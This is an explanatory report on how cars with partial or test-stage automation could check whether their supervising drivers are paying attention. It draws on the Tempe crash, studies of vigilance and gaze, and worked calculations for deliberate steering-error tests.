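# Testing whether drivers who supervise automated cars are paying attention

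## What a supervising driver has to do, and why attention lapses

Many cars now on sale can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches of road, but they make mistakes. A supervising driver watches the car as it drives itself and must take over when it makes a mistake. This works only if the driver is paying attention. One common way to check is driver monitoring, which means observing the driver's eyes, head or hands. In an attention test, the car creates or selects an event that an attentive driver is likely to respond to and an inattentive driver is not. For example, it might make a small deliberate steering error that the driver ought to correct, or give a prompt about a pedestrian that the driver has to answer.

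### Who is driving at each level

The usual standard for classifying automation, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). At Level 2 the car controls both its steering and its speed, typically by holding the middle of a lane and keeping its distance from the vehicle in front. The human still counts as the driver, even with both feet off the pedals. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, repeats SAE's wording that the person "must constantly supervise" the feature, and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed.

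At Level 3 the car drives, and the human has to take over when the car requests it. At Level 4 the car never needs a human to take over, but it works only under limited conditions, as a local driverless taxi does. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the US road-safety regulator, describes the human's role as "you drive, you monitor" at Level 2 and "you ride" at Level 4.

A Level 3 car has to ask the driver for help, but the engineer Phil Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that Level 2 automation has no duty to warn anyone of a problem, because the human is supposed to spot it. A Level 2 driver must therefore be ready for a silent failure, an error by the automation that comes with no warning. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reported that NHTSA had moved an investigation of Tesla's self-driving feature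 to a stage that could end in a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA had opened that investigation after crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the feature failed to alert drivers to take control.

A supervising driver has little time to respond to a silent failure. Koopman estimates that a normal drive can turn fatal in "a handful or two of seconds", while a driver who has tuned out can easily need tens of seconds to work out what is going on.

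### Owners and safety drivers

Most supervising drivers are ordinary people in their own cars. Tesla renamed its feature Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after experts and regulators complained that the old name was misleading. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and Dnistran reported in December 2026 that its users had driven a billion miles that way in five years (*Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). Nobody sets these drivers' hours or reviews their performance, and Koopman is not confident that they have read the manual.

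A safety driver is a supervising driver whom a company pays to oversee a test vehicle. The vehicle is often a Level 4 prototype, which the company hopes will one day need no human but does not yet trust to drive unsupervised. It still counts as Level 4 under SAE's rules. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, explains that the level depends on what the designers intend, regardless of who is in the front seat. (Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs a driverless taxi service.) Koopman concludes from this that it is hard in practice to tell a Level 4 test car with a safety driver from a Level 2 car with its owner, since the difference lies mostly in what the manufacturer intends.

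The human's task is much the same in both cars, but the circumstances differ. A safety driver gets training and has an employer who can look at the video afterwards. A safety driver may also have to spend a whole shift watching the same few miles of road go by uneventfully.

### How attention lapses

Researchers have several easily confused terms for what goes wrong. One is the vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare events as time spent watching grows. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), concluded from Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. On a dull road, attention may lapse sooner. Marc Green's essay *Death By Uber 3* describes a simulator study by Missy Cummings in which the average driver began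 "checking out" after 20 minutes and some after only eight.

Passive fatigue is tiredness caused by having too little to do. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, distinguish it from active fatigue, which builds up with prolonged mental effort, and from fatigue caused by lack of sleep. They cite a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues in which people only monitored an automated car. The participants' pupils shrank during the session, a sign of falling arousal. By the end they reported more mind-wandering, and they tended to react more slowly when picking out an odd sound from a series.

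Researchers still disagree about why watching wears people down. One theory is that the task is so monotonous that the mind wanders. Another is that sustained attention is hard work and eventually exhausts the mental resources it requires. Chong and Baldwin suspect that the theories describe different kinds of fatigue. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, emphasize monotony because partial automation on a highway leaves the driver so little to do. The cause matters in practice because an exhausted driver needs a break rather than the extra activity that would help a bored one.

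A distracted driver is paying attention to something else, such as a phone. Complacency is harder to define. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, treats it as inadequate monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system rarely fails. A complacent driver can be wide awake and facing forward but not expect anything to go wrong. Green objects that "complacency" is folk psychology, a label that explains nothing. That may be right, but the behaviour it labels is real, and Green relies on it too.

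Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that these states overlap and are difficult to tell apart, but say they "call for different interventions". A driver who is short of sleep needs to sleep, and making the drive more interesting will not change that. A driver with passive fatigue might do well with a shorter stint or a more active role. For a distracted driver, an attention reminder (a warning to look at the road or hold the wheel) may be enough. The same reminder does little for a complacent driver who is already looking at the road, because it does not change the driver's belief that the car will cope.

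One of these states can also lead to another. Drowsy drivers take up other activities to stay awake, and Chong and Baldwin describe people in a vigilance decrement as vulnerable to both distraction and drowsiness. Drivers sometimes pick up a phone because they are already bored.

### The irony of automation

Bainbridge was writing about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. She complained that designers automate because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those same operators to handle whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. The worst of these leftover tasks is monitoring, because the company installs the automatic system to do the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the system is doing it properly. Operators will not watch the system effectively once it has worked acceptably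 for a long time. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators' skills also fade, so they are out of practice when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over.

Driving researchers sum this up as an "irony of automation" in which people watch a system less, and become less able to step in, as it improves. Koopman gives the example of a car that is supposed to stop at stop signs. If it misses half of them, its driver will be ready to brake at every one, but if it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any driver will be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth. Better automation therefore does not translate directly into safety, because failures become rarer but drivers are more likely to have stopped watching for them.

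In 2012 and 2013, Google let employees who had not worked on the technology try a system that drove within its lane on freeways and needed constant human supervision. They had two hours of training on what the system could and could not do, and they knew that cameras were filming them. Favaro and colleagues later reported that the footage showed people using personal devices at length and taking their hands off the wheel for long periods. Some had microsleeps, and some slept at the wheel for extended periods. By the end, every participant had clearly been inattentive at times.

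Incautious behaviour was more common in longer sessions, occurring in 66% of those over 30 minutes and 11% of those under 15. The pattern was evident within two weeks of use. Part of the gap must come from exposure, since a longer drive offers more chances to lapse, but exposure alone is unlikely to explain all of it. If lapses came at a constant rate and the short sessions averaged ten minutes, the long ones would have to average about an hour and a half to produce these figures.

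These findings warrant some caution because Favaro and colleagues give the percentages in a footnote, without the number of drivers or sessions behind them, and because Waymo has a commercial interest in concluding that the human should be taken out of the loop altogether. The company turned to Level 4 partly because of what it saw, but it kept human supervisors for testing and built a fatigue programme for them. Still, some of the drivers fell asleep even though they knew that their employer was filming them and that the system was experimental.

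### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on an 11-mile test loop. One safety driver sat behind the wheel, and she had covered the same route in autonomous mode 73 times.

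The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted path is standing still or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
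| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around | Looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Hold continues | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; alert sounds and a gentle slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
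| 0.02 | Automation disengages at 39 mph | Takes the steering wheel |

The software tracked the woman for more than five seconds without ever correctly predicting her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her movement history, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had deliberately delayed emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited one second for the hazard to resolve or for the operator to act. If full permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving, so the operator was the main safeguard.

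The driver was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that she looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving, and that she looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Investigators ruled out fatigue and named her visual distraction as the probable cause of the crash, calling it a typical effect of automation complacency.

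The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Green thinks this overestimates what a supervising driver can do. In a simulator study by Merat and Jamson, people driving manually reacted to a vehicle cutting in after about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising an automated car took about 2.4, which is near the lower end of the NTSB's range. The simulated hazard differed from the one in Tempe, so the study does not show what would have happened there, and Green accepts that the odds would have been better if the driver had been looking ahead. But the result suggests that supervising drivers may respond too late even when they are watching the road.

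Uber banned phones and required operators to hover their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but it had no regular way of checking whether they complied. Managers could review video from the inward-facing camera, but by the company's account they seldom did, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, in the eleven months to February 2018 managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy this way. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched footage of this operator before the crash. Her record was clean, and she had received a reward for her performance the previous quarter. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in the car, who might have noticed the phone. After the crash, it brought the second person back and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several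 seconds.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the automation sounded an alert that it was disengaging. The operator took control within three seconds, logged the event on a tablet and switched the automation back on. According to the streaming records, the show was already playing by then, so she could respond promptly to an audible warning while doing something other than watching the road. For the rest of the trip the tablet required no input from her, and the camera recorded her face, but nobody was likely to review the footage. How could the car have detected during those 19 minutes that she wasn't watching the road?

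## What counts as a test of attention

Driver monitoring could have detected that the operator in Tempe was looking down, because a camera can record where a driver's eyes point. Such a recording is much weaker evidence of whether the driver has understood what is ahead or would brake for it.

An attention test tries to determine whether a driver is paying attention by provoking a response, which the driver must give within a set time and in a form the car can detect. It is easy to find an event that attentive drivers will respond to, but harder to find one that only they will respond to. Almost anyone will respond to a loud chime. The Tempe operator did so while her show was playing, so she would have passed a test that used the chime.

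Attention reminders, unlike tests, are meant to change what the driver is doing. *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle* (DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki, 2020) distinguishes a "monitor" that decides whether the driver is inattentive from a "notifier" that responds. An attention test supplies evidence for the monitor's decision. Responding, for example by sounding a chime or slowing the car, is a separate step. A single prompt can both test and remind, but the result is then hard to interpret, because a drowsy driver roused by the prompt may pass the test.

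A test can pass an inattentive driver (a false pass) or fail an attentive one (a false fail). A false pass can leave a sleeping driver undisturbed, while a false fail can trigger a pointless warning. DiMatteo and colleagues worry that drivers who get too many pointless warnings will start to ignore them. They also complain that most researchers treat the two errors as equally bad. They would accept many more false fails to get fewer false passes, provided that someone can design a warning that still works after many repetitions.

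### Hands and eyes

A test may show that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, they understand the scene, or they are ready to act, but none of these guarantees the others.

Some cars periodically prompt the driver to nudge the steering wheel. This has the form of an attention test, with the prompt as the event and the nudge as the response, but the driver can respond without looking at the road. A nudge shows that the driver was awake enough to notice the prompt. The test is likely to pass many drivers who aren't paying attention to the road, even before nudging becomes a habit.

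Google's patent *Detecting driver grip on steering wheel* (Lombrozo, 2014) describes a way to check, without asking the driver, whether their hands are on the wheel. The power-steering motor wiggles the wheel, typically by less than one degree, while a sensor measures the twisting force between motor and wheel. If nobody is holding the wheel, it follows the motor after a delay, with little force. If the driver is gripping it, their hands and arms resist the movement, and the force rises almost as soon as the motor moves. The motor also needs more power, which gives the computer a second way to detect a grip. One intended use was to confirm that the driver was holding the wheel before the car handed back control.

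The result depends on the driver's grip and the mass of their arms, and the driver doesn't have to notice anything, so this isn't a test of attention even though the car does something deliberately and measures the result. Someone who has dozed off while holding the wheel could pass, and someone watching the road with their hands in their lap would fail. Lombrozo reasonably suggests that a released wheel may mean the driver has fallen asleep or become distracted, but a held wheel does not show that the driver is alert. A deliberate error in the car's path is different because the driver has to notice that the car is going the wrong way.

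Cameras can already detect obvious inattention, such as closed eyes or phone use. According to *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026), the next step is to work out whether the driver has registered a particular hazard, such as an approaching pedestrian. The car could then warn the driver only if they have missed the hazard.

*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple test of attention in Sydney. Seven people took turns playing the safety driver, for 25 laps in all. An infrared camera estimated which way each driver's head was facing, while the car's cameras and laser scanner located nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The software calculated what share of these objects the driver had faced, giving half weight to those at the edge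 of the driver's assumed field of view. It then classified attention as "regular" on 15 laps and "low" on 10. Every driver's first lap was regular, and five of the seven later had at least one low lap.

That pattern is consistent with growing complacency, but the study did not measure attention independently. The sorting algorithm divides any data into two groups, so some laps would probably have been labeled "low" even if everyone had been paying attention. The camera also tracked heads rather than eyes.

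The Sydney system was driver monitoring, not an attention test, because no single object had a required response or a deadline. One could argue that the car selects a pedestrian and that turning towards the pedestrian is the response, but the system scored drivers on all the objects it detected around them, including parked cars that an attentive driver may have no reason to look at. Even on the regular laps, drivers faced only 30% to 60% of the vehicles. The system would become an attention test if the car picked out one pedestrian about to step into the road and gave the driver two seconds to look.

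Such a test would still fail many attentive drivers. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues in which drivers looked within two degrees of relevant road users 72.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for irrelevant ones. At that rate, a driver might not look directly at about one relevant road user in four, perhaps because peripheral vision was enough.

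The technology also makes mistakes about what the driver is looking at. Cao and colleagues' system, calibrated for each recording, correctly identified about 80% of the task-relevant objects that drivers looked at in real driving. *TransGaze-Object* (Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for 35 professional drivers in dense traffic in Kanpur, India, compared with 51% for the older approach of estimating a point of gaze and then finding the nearest object. The two groups used different methods and data, but crowded streets are harder because more objects are close together.

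### Looking without acting

Even a perfect gaze tracker would not show what a driver was about to do. In 2018, researchers at Volvo Cars reported three experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. All were Volvo employees, but none worked on automated driving. After the car had followed another vehicle for half an hour, that vehicle swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds ahead.

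The first 30 drivers had brief instructions and no attention reminders, and their car braked by itself. More than a third of them looked away for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The other 76 had fuller instructions and reminders, and their car did not brake. The reminders kept their eyes on the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, these drivers spent 93% of the time looking along the car's path, compared with 76% in the first group. But 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still crashed.

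Holding the wheel did not solve the problem either. Half of the last 60 drivers also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who only got reminders to look, a difference small enough to be chance. All 60 had been told in training that the car could not detect objects in the road. The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. Many said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle or had realised too late that it wouldn't.

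Drivers who looked away were still more likely to crash. Among the last 60, six of the 16 who crashed glanced away during the final five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. But across both groups, 15 of the 21 who crashed kept their eyes on the road throughout those five seconds, so a gaze camera would not have detected a problem.

The 28% figure does not give a crash rate for real roads, because the drivers were on a closed track with researchers in the car, and some reasoned that hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't be dangerous. The choice of obstacle does not explain the result. A sensible driver might choose to run over a rubbish bag, but drivers hit the inflatable car about as often (8 of 30, against 13 of 46 for the bag).

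Volvo's researchers concluded that these drivers were paying attention but wrongly predicted what the car would do. If so, a test that required them to intervene would have wrongly recorded them as inattentive. That error hardly matters for avoiding a crash, since they were not going to intervene in time. In one of the experiments, the car also drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and 6 of 16 drivers let it. A test of that kind can detect both complacent and distracted drivers, but it cannot distinguish between them.

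Understanding is harder to measure than gaze. Researchers often measure it with questionnaires, but these interrupt the driving. *Quantitative Evaluation of driver's situation awareness in virtual driving* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses eye movements to calculate separate scores for perceiving a scene, comprehending it and predicting what will happen next. The scores correlated with driving performance in virtual reality, which makes them useful for comparing drivers, but they do not establish that a particular driver has understood a particular hazard.

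Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, instead define an attentive driver as one who could respond in time to a request to take over, even at the car's maximum permitted speed. Their proposed system uses a neural network that predicts takeovers from data such as eye movements, heart rate and sweating. It was 96% accurate at predicting whether a driver would respond to a request, and 83% accurate at predicting how well they would then drive. But a silent failure comes with no request, so a driver who would respond well to a request might not notice the failure.

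A driver's mind can also be busy while their eyes are on the road. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had 20 people supervise a simulated car as it drove round a bend. Each person did 192 short trials. In every trial, the steering developed an error without warning, and the driver had to take over before the car left the road. In half of the trials, the driver also counted target letters in a stream of speech.

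The listening task made people respond about a fifth of a second later on average. They also steered about 12% less sharply than they would have without it, given the same time left before leaving the lane. These effects matter when time is short. For a failure that would take the car out of its lane in two seconds, Mole and colleagues' model predicted that 4.4% of drivers doing the listening task would leave the road, compared with 1.3% of those without it. Mole and colleagues regard these figures as a best case, since the participants knew failures were coming and had no traffic to deal with.

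How the driver and the car share the steering may affect readiness too. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues put 24 people in a simulator at Delft University of Technology, where they overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. In each of eight automated trials, the car steered into the path of a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider. In four trials, the driver and the automation steered together; the driver could feel the automation's force through the wheel, and the automation could sense the driver's. In the other four, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel hard enough to override it.

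Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster when they shared the steering. However, George and colleagues timed the reactions differently in the two modes. With shared steering, they recorded when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's, and in the other mode they recorded when the driver gained control. The time left before a collision at the closest approach to the motorcyclist is a fairer comparison, and shared steering increased it by only 0.35 standard deviations. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and it did so in every automated trial of under two minutes, so the experiment does not show whether shared steering prevents lapses on a long, uneventful drive.

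### What a pass or a fail proves

Suppose that 20% of drivers are inattentive at any given moment, and that attentive drivers pass a test 95% of the time and inattentive drivers pass it 30% of the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate how to interpret a result. If 1,000 drivers take the test, the expected results are as follows.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 760 | 40 | 800 |
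| Inattentive | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 drivers who fail, 140 are inattentive, so one fail raises the probability of inattention from 20% to about 78%. Of the 820 who pass, 60 are inattentive, so one pass lowers the probability from 20% to about 7%. Whatever the starting probability, a fail multiplies the odds of inattention by 14 (70% divided by 5%), and a pass multiplies them by about 0.32 (30% divided by 95%).

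The answer depends heavily on how common inattention is. If only 2% of drivers were inattentive, failing the same test would raise the probability that a driver was inattentive to only 22%, so most of the drivers who failed would have been paying attention. Failing a second test would raise the probability to about 80%, if the two results were independent. That is a good reason for a car to test again before taking a drastic step such as locking the driver out of the automation.

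Independence is a strong assumption, because a driver who has learned to respond without watching the road may pass every time, however often the test is repeated. If inattentive drivers passed 90% of the time instead of 30%, and attentive drivers still passed 95% of the time, a pass would lower the probability of inattention only from 20% to 19%, which is almost no reassurance.

### How often a test coincides with a lapse

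A test can detect a lapse only while the lapse is happening. If tests arrive at random at an average rate r, the probability that at least one falls within a lapse of length L is 1 − exp(−rL). This is because the lapse can be divided into many tiny slices of time, each with a chance slightly below 1 of containing no test. The product of these chances is exp(−rL), the probability that the whole lapse contains no test.

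| Length of lapse | 6 tests an hour | 30 tests an hour | 60 tests an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.7% | 8% | 15% |
| 26.5 seconds | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| 2 minutes | 18% | 63% | 86% |

The middle row shows how long the Tempe operator looked down without a break on the lap before the crash. Even tests given once a minute on average would probably have missed that look.

These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that drivers fail every test that falls within a lapse. If inattentive drivers pass 30% of the time, six tests an hour would detect only 13% of two-minute lapses. Spacing the tests evenly helps very little, because a test exactly every ten minutes would fall within 20% of two-minute lapses, rather than 18%, and drivers could learn when to expect it.

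Occasional tests are better at identifying drivers who are often inattentive. At six tests an hour, a safety driver who looked at a phone 34% of the time, as the Tempe operator did, would face about 19 tests over ten 19-minute drives. Using the same invented pass rates, that driver would fail about five of them, while a driver who paid attention throughout would fail about one. A manager could use that difference to decide whose video to review, but it would come too late to protect a pedestrian who stepped out during one of the early drives.

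## Deliberate errors in the car's path or speed

An injected perturbation is a small, bounded error that a car adds to its planned path or speed to test whether the driver corrects it. Like a silent failure, it comes without warning.

### Templeton's "fake failures"

Brad Templeton, who had trained as a safety driver for Google, proposed such a test in *Should Tesla disable your Autopilot if you're not diligent?* (2016), shortly after a Tesla owner died in a car that was steering itself. It works as follows:

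1. The car checks that there is nobody nearby in the next lane.
2. It drifts towards that lane.
3. If the driver steers back, the test is over and the car carries on as normal.
4. If the driver does nothing, the car steers itself back, either when it reaches the line or after going a few inches over it.
5. The car sounds an alarm and switches the feature off for a while.
6. A driver who keeps failing loses the feature for good.

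The threat of losing the feature is meant to keep drivers watching, so Templeton wanted manufacturers to warn buyers about it and to state in the contract whether drivers who lost the feature would get a refund. He also suggested a special key for the owner, because otherwise a careless friend who borrowed the car could get the feature disabled. Paid safety drivers would take the same test, and those who failed would come off the job for retraining.

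A deliberate drift needed no extra hardware inside the cabin, which was an advantage because Teslas at the time had no camera to track the driver's gaze. It might need better sensors on the outside, though. Templeton doubted that Tesla's rear radar could reliably detect a car approaching very fast from behind, but he thought the existing sensors were probably good enough for a nudge of a few inches.

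Drivers also have to watch the car's speed. To test this, Templeton proposed a variant in which the car normally keeps a longer gap than it needs, then occasionally creeps up to a shorter gap that is still safe. The car must always be able to brake in time if the vehicle in front slows down, even if the braking is uncomfortable. He conceded that this is awkward in practice, because the recommended two-second gap is longer than most people leave, and in heavy traffic other cars move into it. He suggested letting drivers choose their own gap and training them to recognise what is too close.

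Even then, the error would be hard to see. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), shortening the gap from two seconds to 1.5 means closing from 60 metres to 45. If the car gains two metres every second, that takes 7.5 seconds, and no painted line shows the driver that the gap has changed. Mole and colleagues cite work by Piccinini and colleagues in which drivers braked later after a silent failure of adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and later still when the failure was mild.

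Templeton also considered a test with no driving error, in which the words "intervene now" appear on the windscreen for a second or two and the driver must take over. He called this safe but thought drivers might well game it.

A Toyota patent application, *Method to Gain Driver's Attention for Autonomous Vehicle* (Caveney, 2016), describes a similar movement with a different purpose, which is to remind the driver to pay attention. The whole car wobbles briefly from side to side when the automation is having difficulty, for example because the lane markings are worn or because it is taking more than half a second to calculate a path. The wobble is a warning that the driver may soon have to take over, and a chime or a message can follow. The car checks whether the driver takes control, but it does not score the response to the wobble itself.

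### Adding an error to the planned path

In its simplest form, the path the car follows is the planned path plus a disturbance:

y(t) = p(t) + d(t), with |d(t)| ≤ D

Here p(t) is the position in the lane that the car would normally take at time t, d(t) is the deliberate error, and D is the largest error the designers allow. The same formula works for speed or following distance. The car also needs limits on how fast d(t) can change and how long the error can last.

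Engineers already add disturbances like this for other reasons. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes adding them to an expert's steering while collecting data to train a self-driving system. Each disturbance was a triangular pulse, rising steadily to a peak and then falling back to zero:

s(t) = σγ × max(0, 1 − |2(t − t₀)/τ − 1|)

The pulse starts at time t₀ and lasts τ seconds, which the researchers drew at random between 0.5 and 2. Its peak size is γ, and its direction, left or right, depends on σ, which is randomly +1 or −1. They chose this shape because it resembles the smooth drift of a poorly trained controller, and an attention test could use it for the same reason.

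However, they added the pulse to the steering angle, which is riskier than adding it to the path. A short pulse to the left leaves the car pointing slightly left, so it keeps moving sideways until someone or something straightens it. In a test on a public road, designers need to limit how far the car moves sideways, not just how far the wheel turns.

The car could drift once, as in Templeton's proposal, and wait a few seconds for a correction. Alternatively, it could add low-level noise all the time, so that the error d(t) always varies slightly, and check whether the driver tends to steer against it. If u(t) is the force the driver applies to the wheel, the car can average −u(t) × d(t − k) over a stretch of driving, where k is a delay in seconds. A clearly positive average means that the driver has been pushing against the error from k seconds earlier.

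The delay matters because, as with Lombrozo's grip detector, even a sleeping driver's arms resist a moving wheel almost at once. Resistance can count as a sign of attention only if it comes after a human reaction time, which is likely between half a second and two seconds for a steering error.

Even this precaution fails if the noise changes too slowly. If d(t) completes a smooth swing from side to side and back every ten seconds, its correlation with its value one second earlier is still 0.81, so the passive resistance of the driver's arms would look much like a delayed response. The noise has to be unpredictable from one second to the next, but slow enough that the car moves noticeably before the error reverses.

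Measuring attention with noise also takes time. If an attentive driver's steering has a correlation of 0.3 with the delayed error, and the error takes a new, independent value every two seconds, the car needs about 44 values, or a minute and a half, before the correlation is twice what chance would typically produce. With a correlation of 0.1, it needs 13 minutes. These correlations are illustrative, but they suggest that noise is better for estimating how attentive someone has been over the past several minutes than for detecting a short look at a phone. Noise is also useless while the driver's hands are off the wheel, because there is no steering to measure.

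### How much room a lane leaves

A single drift has to be large enough for an attentive driver to notice and small enough to be safe. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so if it drifts at 0.25 metres per second, it reaches the line in 3.4 seconds.

The start of the drift is a poor test of attention, because cars wander within their lanes anyway. In *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, Saito, Itoh and Inagaki had people supervise a simulated car that steered with limited force. Its position in the lane had a standard deviation of about 0.12 metres within a typical 20-second stretch and 0.25 metres over the whole experiment, which included a lot of drowsy driving. If a drift has to exceed twice the larger figure to stand out, its first half metre, which takes two seconds, is hard to tell from ordinary wander.

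The end of the drift can't be used either, because the car must start to recover before it reaches the line. If its steering takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then pushes the car back at a gentle 0.5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 0.11 metres to stop moving sideways, so it must start recovering about three seconds into the drift. That leaves roughly one second in which the error is both conspicuous and safe.

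A slower drift gives drivers more time to respond, but they also take longer to do so. Mole and colleagues fitted an average response time of 0.64T − 0.33 seconds, where T is the time the car would take to leave its lane, so each extra second of T delays the response by about 0.64 seconds. They also cite an estimate that people who have never had to take over respond about a second later than people who have. The table combines these figures with the same lane and gentle recovery.

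| Drift speed (metres per second) | Reaches the line | Car must start to recover | Average response when expecting an error | Average response if surprise adds a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.5 s | 8.2 s | 5.1 s | 6.1 s |
| 0.25 | 3.4 s | 3.0 s | 1.8 s | 2.8 s |
| 0.50 | 1.7 s | 1.0 s | 0.8 s | 1.8 s |

If the car drifts at 0.5 metres per second, it has to correct its path before the average surprised driver has moved. At 0.25 metres per second, the average surprised driver is barely in time, and if responses vary as much as they did in that experiment, about four in ten drivers would be too late. These late responses would all be false fails. Letting the car go 10 centimetres over the line, as in Templeton's bolder version, would give drivers another 0.4 seconds at the slower drift. The estimates are rough because the participants were driving round bends at 18 mph and took over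 by pulling a paddle. The fastest drift in the table is also slightly faster than any they faced.

The slowest drift, by contrast, can let an inattentive driver pass. A driver who looks at a phone for the first five seconds will look up to find the car half a metre off course and still have three seconds to correct it. None of these drifts would reveal that a driver is watching the road while thinking about something else, because the listening task in the same experiment delayed responses by much less than the ordinary variation from one response to the next.

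### What drivers do when the steering is wrong

Romano, Maggi and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior*, tested how people cope with steering that aims at the wrong part of the lane. This can happen when a garage replaces a car's windscreen and refits the camera slightly crooked. The researchers asked sixteen people to drive a simulator at the University of Leeds and stay as close to the middle of the lane as possible. A steering aid nudged the wheel towards the middle, or towards a point up to 0.66 metres to one side.

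The largest errors shifted the car by only 0.07 to 0.10 metres on average, and by up to 0.2 metres for some drivers. Drivers cancelled most of the error but put up with the rest. Romano and colleagues suggest they may have been "satisficing", or settling for a position that was good enough. They also made more small steering corrections, but their ratings of comfort and workload did not change significantly.

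That is encouraging for continuous noise, since it suggests that people can oppose an error without finding it unpleasant. It also suggests that a test needs offsets larger than 10 or 20 centimetres, which an attentive driver may never correct. But these people were steering throughout, with an aid too weak to drive the car alone, and people who are only supervising may let a larger error pass. The errors also grew over the session in a fixed order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the results.

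BMW has tried larger steering errors in real traffic. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested 20 people on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, at about 65 to 70 mph. A trained safety driver sat in the passenger seat with a set of pedals and a button that made the car steer out of its lane. Each person experienced this twice, once with an urgent warning and once without. The car always drifted towards the right shoulder, and the safety driver triggered the error only when the shoulder was clear and the person was paying attention.

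Everyone corrected both errors. In the 18 cases with usable video, drivers started to respond 0.4 to 1.4 seconds after the car began to move sideways, and responded faster with the warning. The safety driver never had to act first, but sometimes helped steady the car after a driver reacted very strongly. Several cars crossed the line with one wheel, even though their drivers were attentive.

These results show that attentive drivers can pass a test of this kind, at least when the error is abrupt. But the sample is so small that even if all 18 pass, the true share of attentive drivers who fail could be as high as 15%. Because Witt and colleagues deliberately left out inattentive drivers, the study cannot show how many of them would also pass. Some participants who grabbed the wheel just as promptly as the rest told interviewers afterwards that the car was responsible for the driving, or that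 it would always warn them in time, so correcting an error doesn't show that a driver understands whose job it is to watch for errors.

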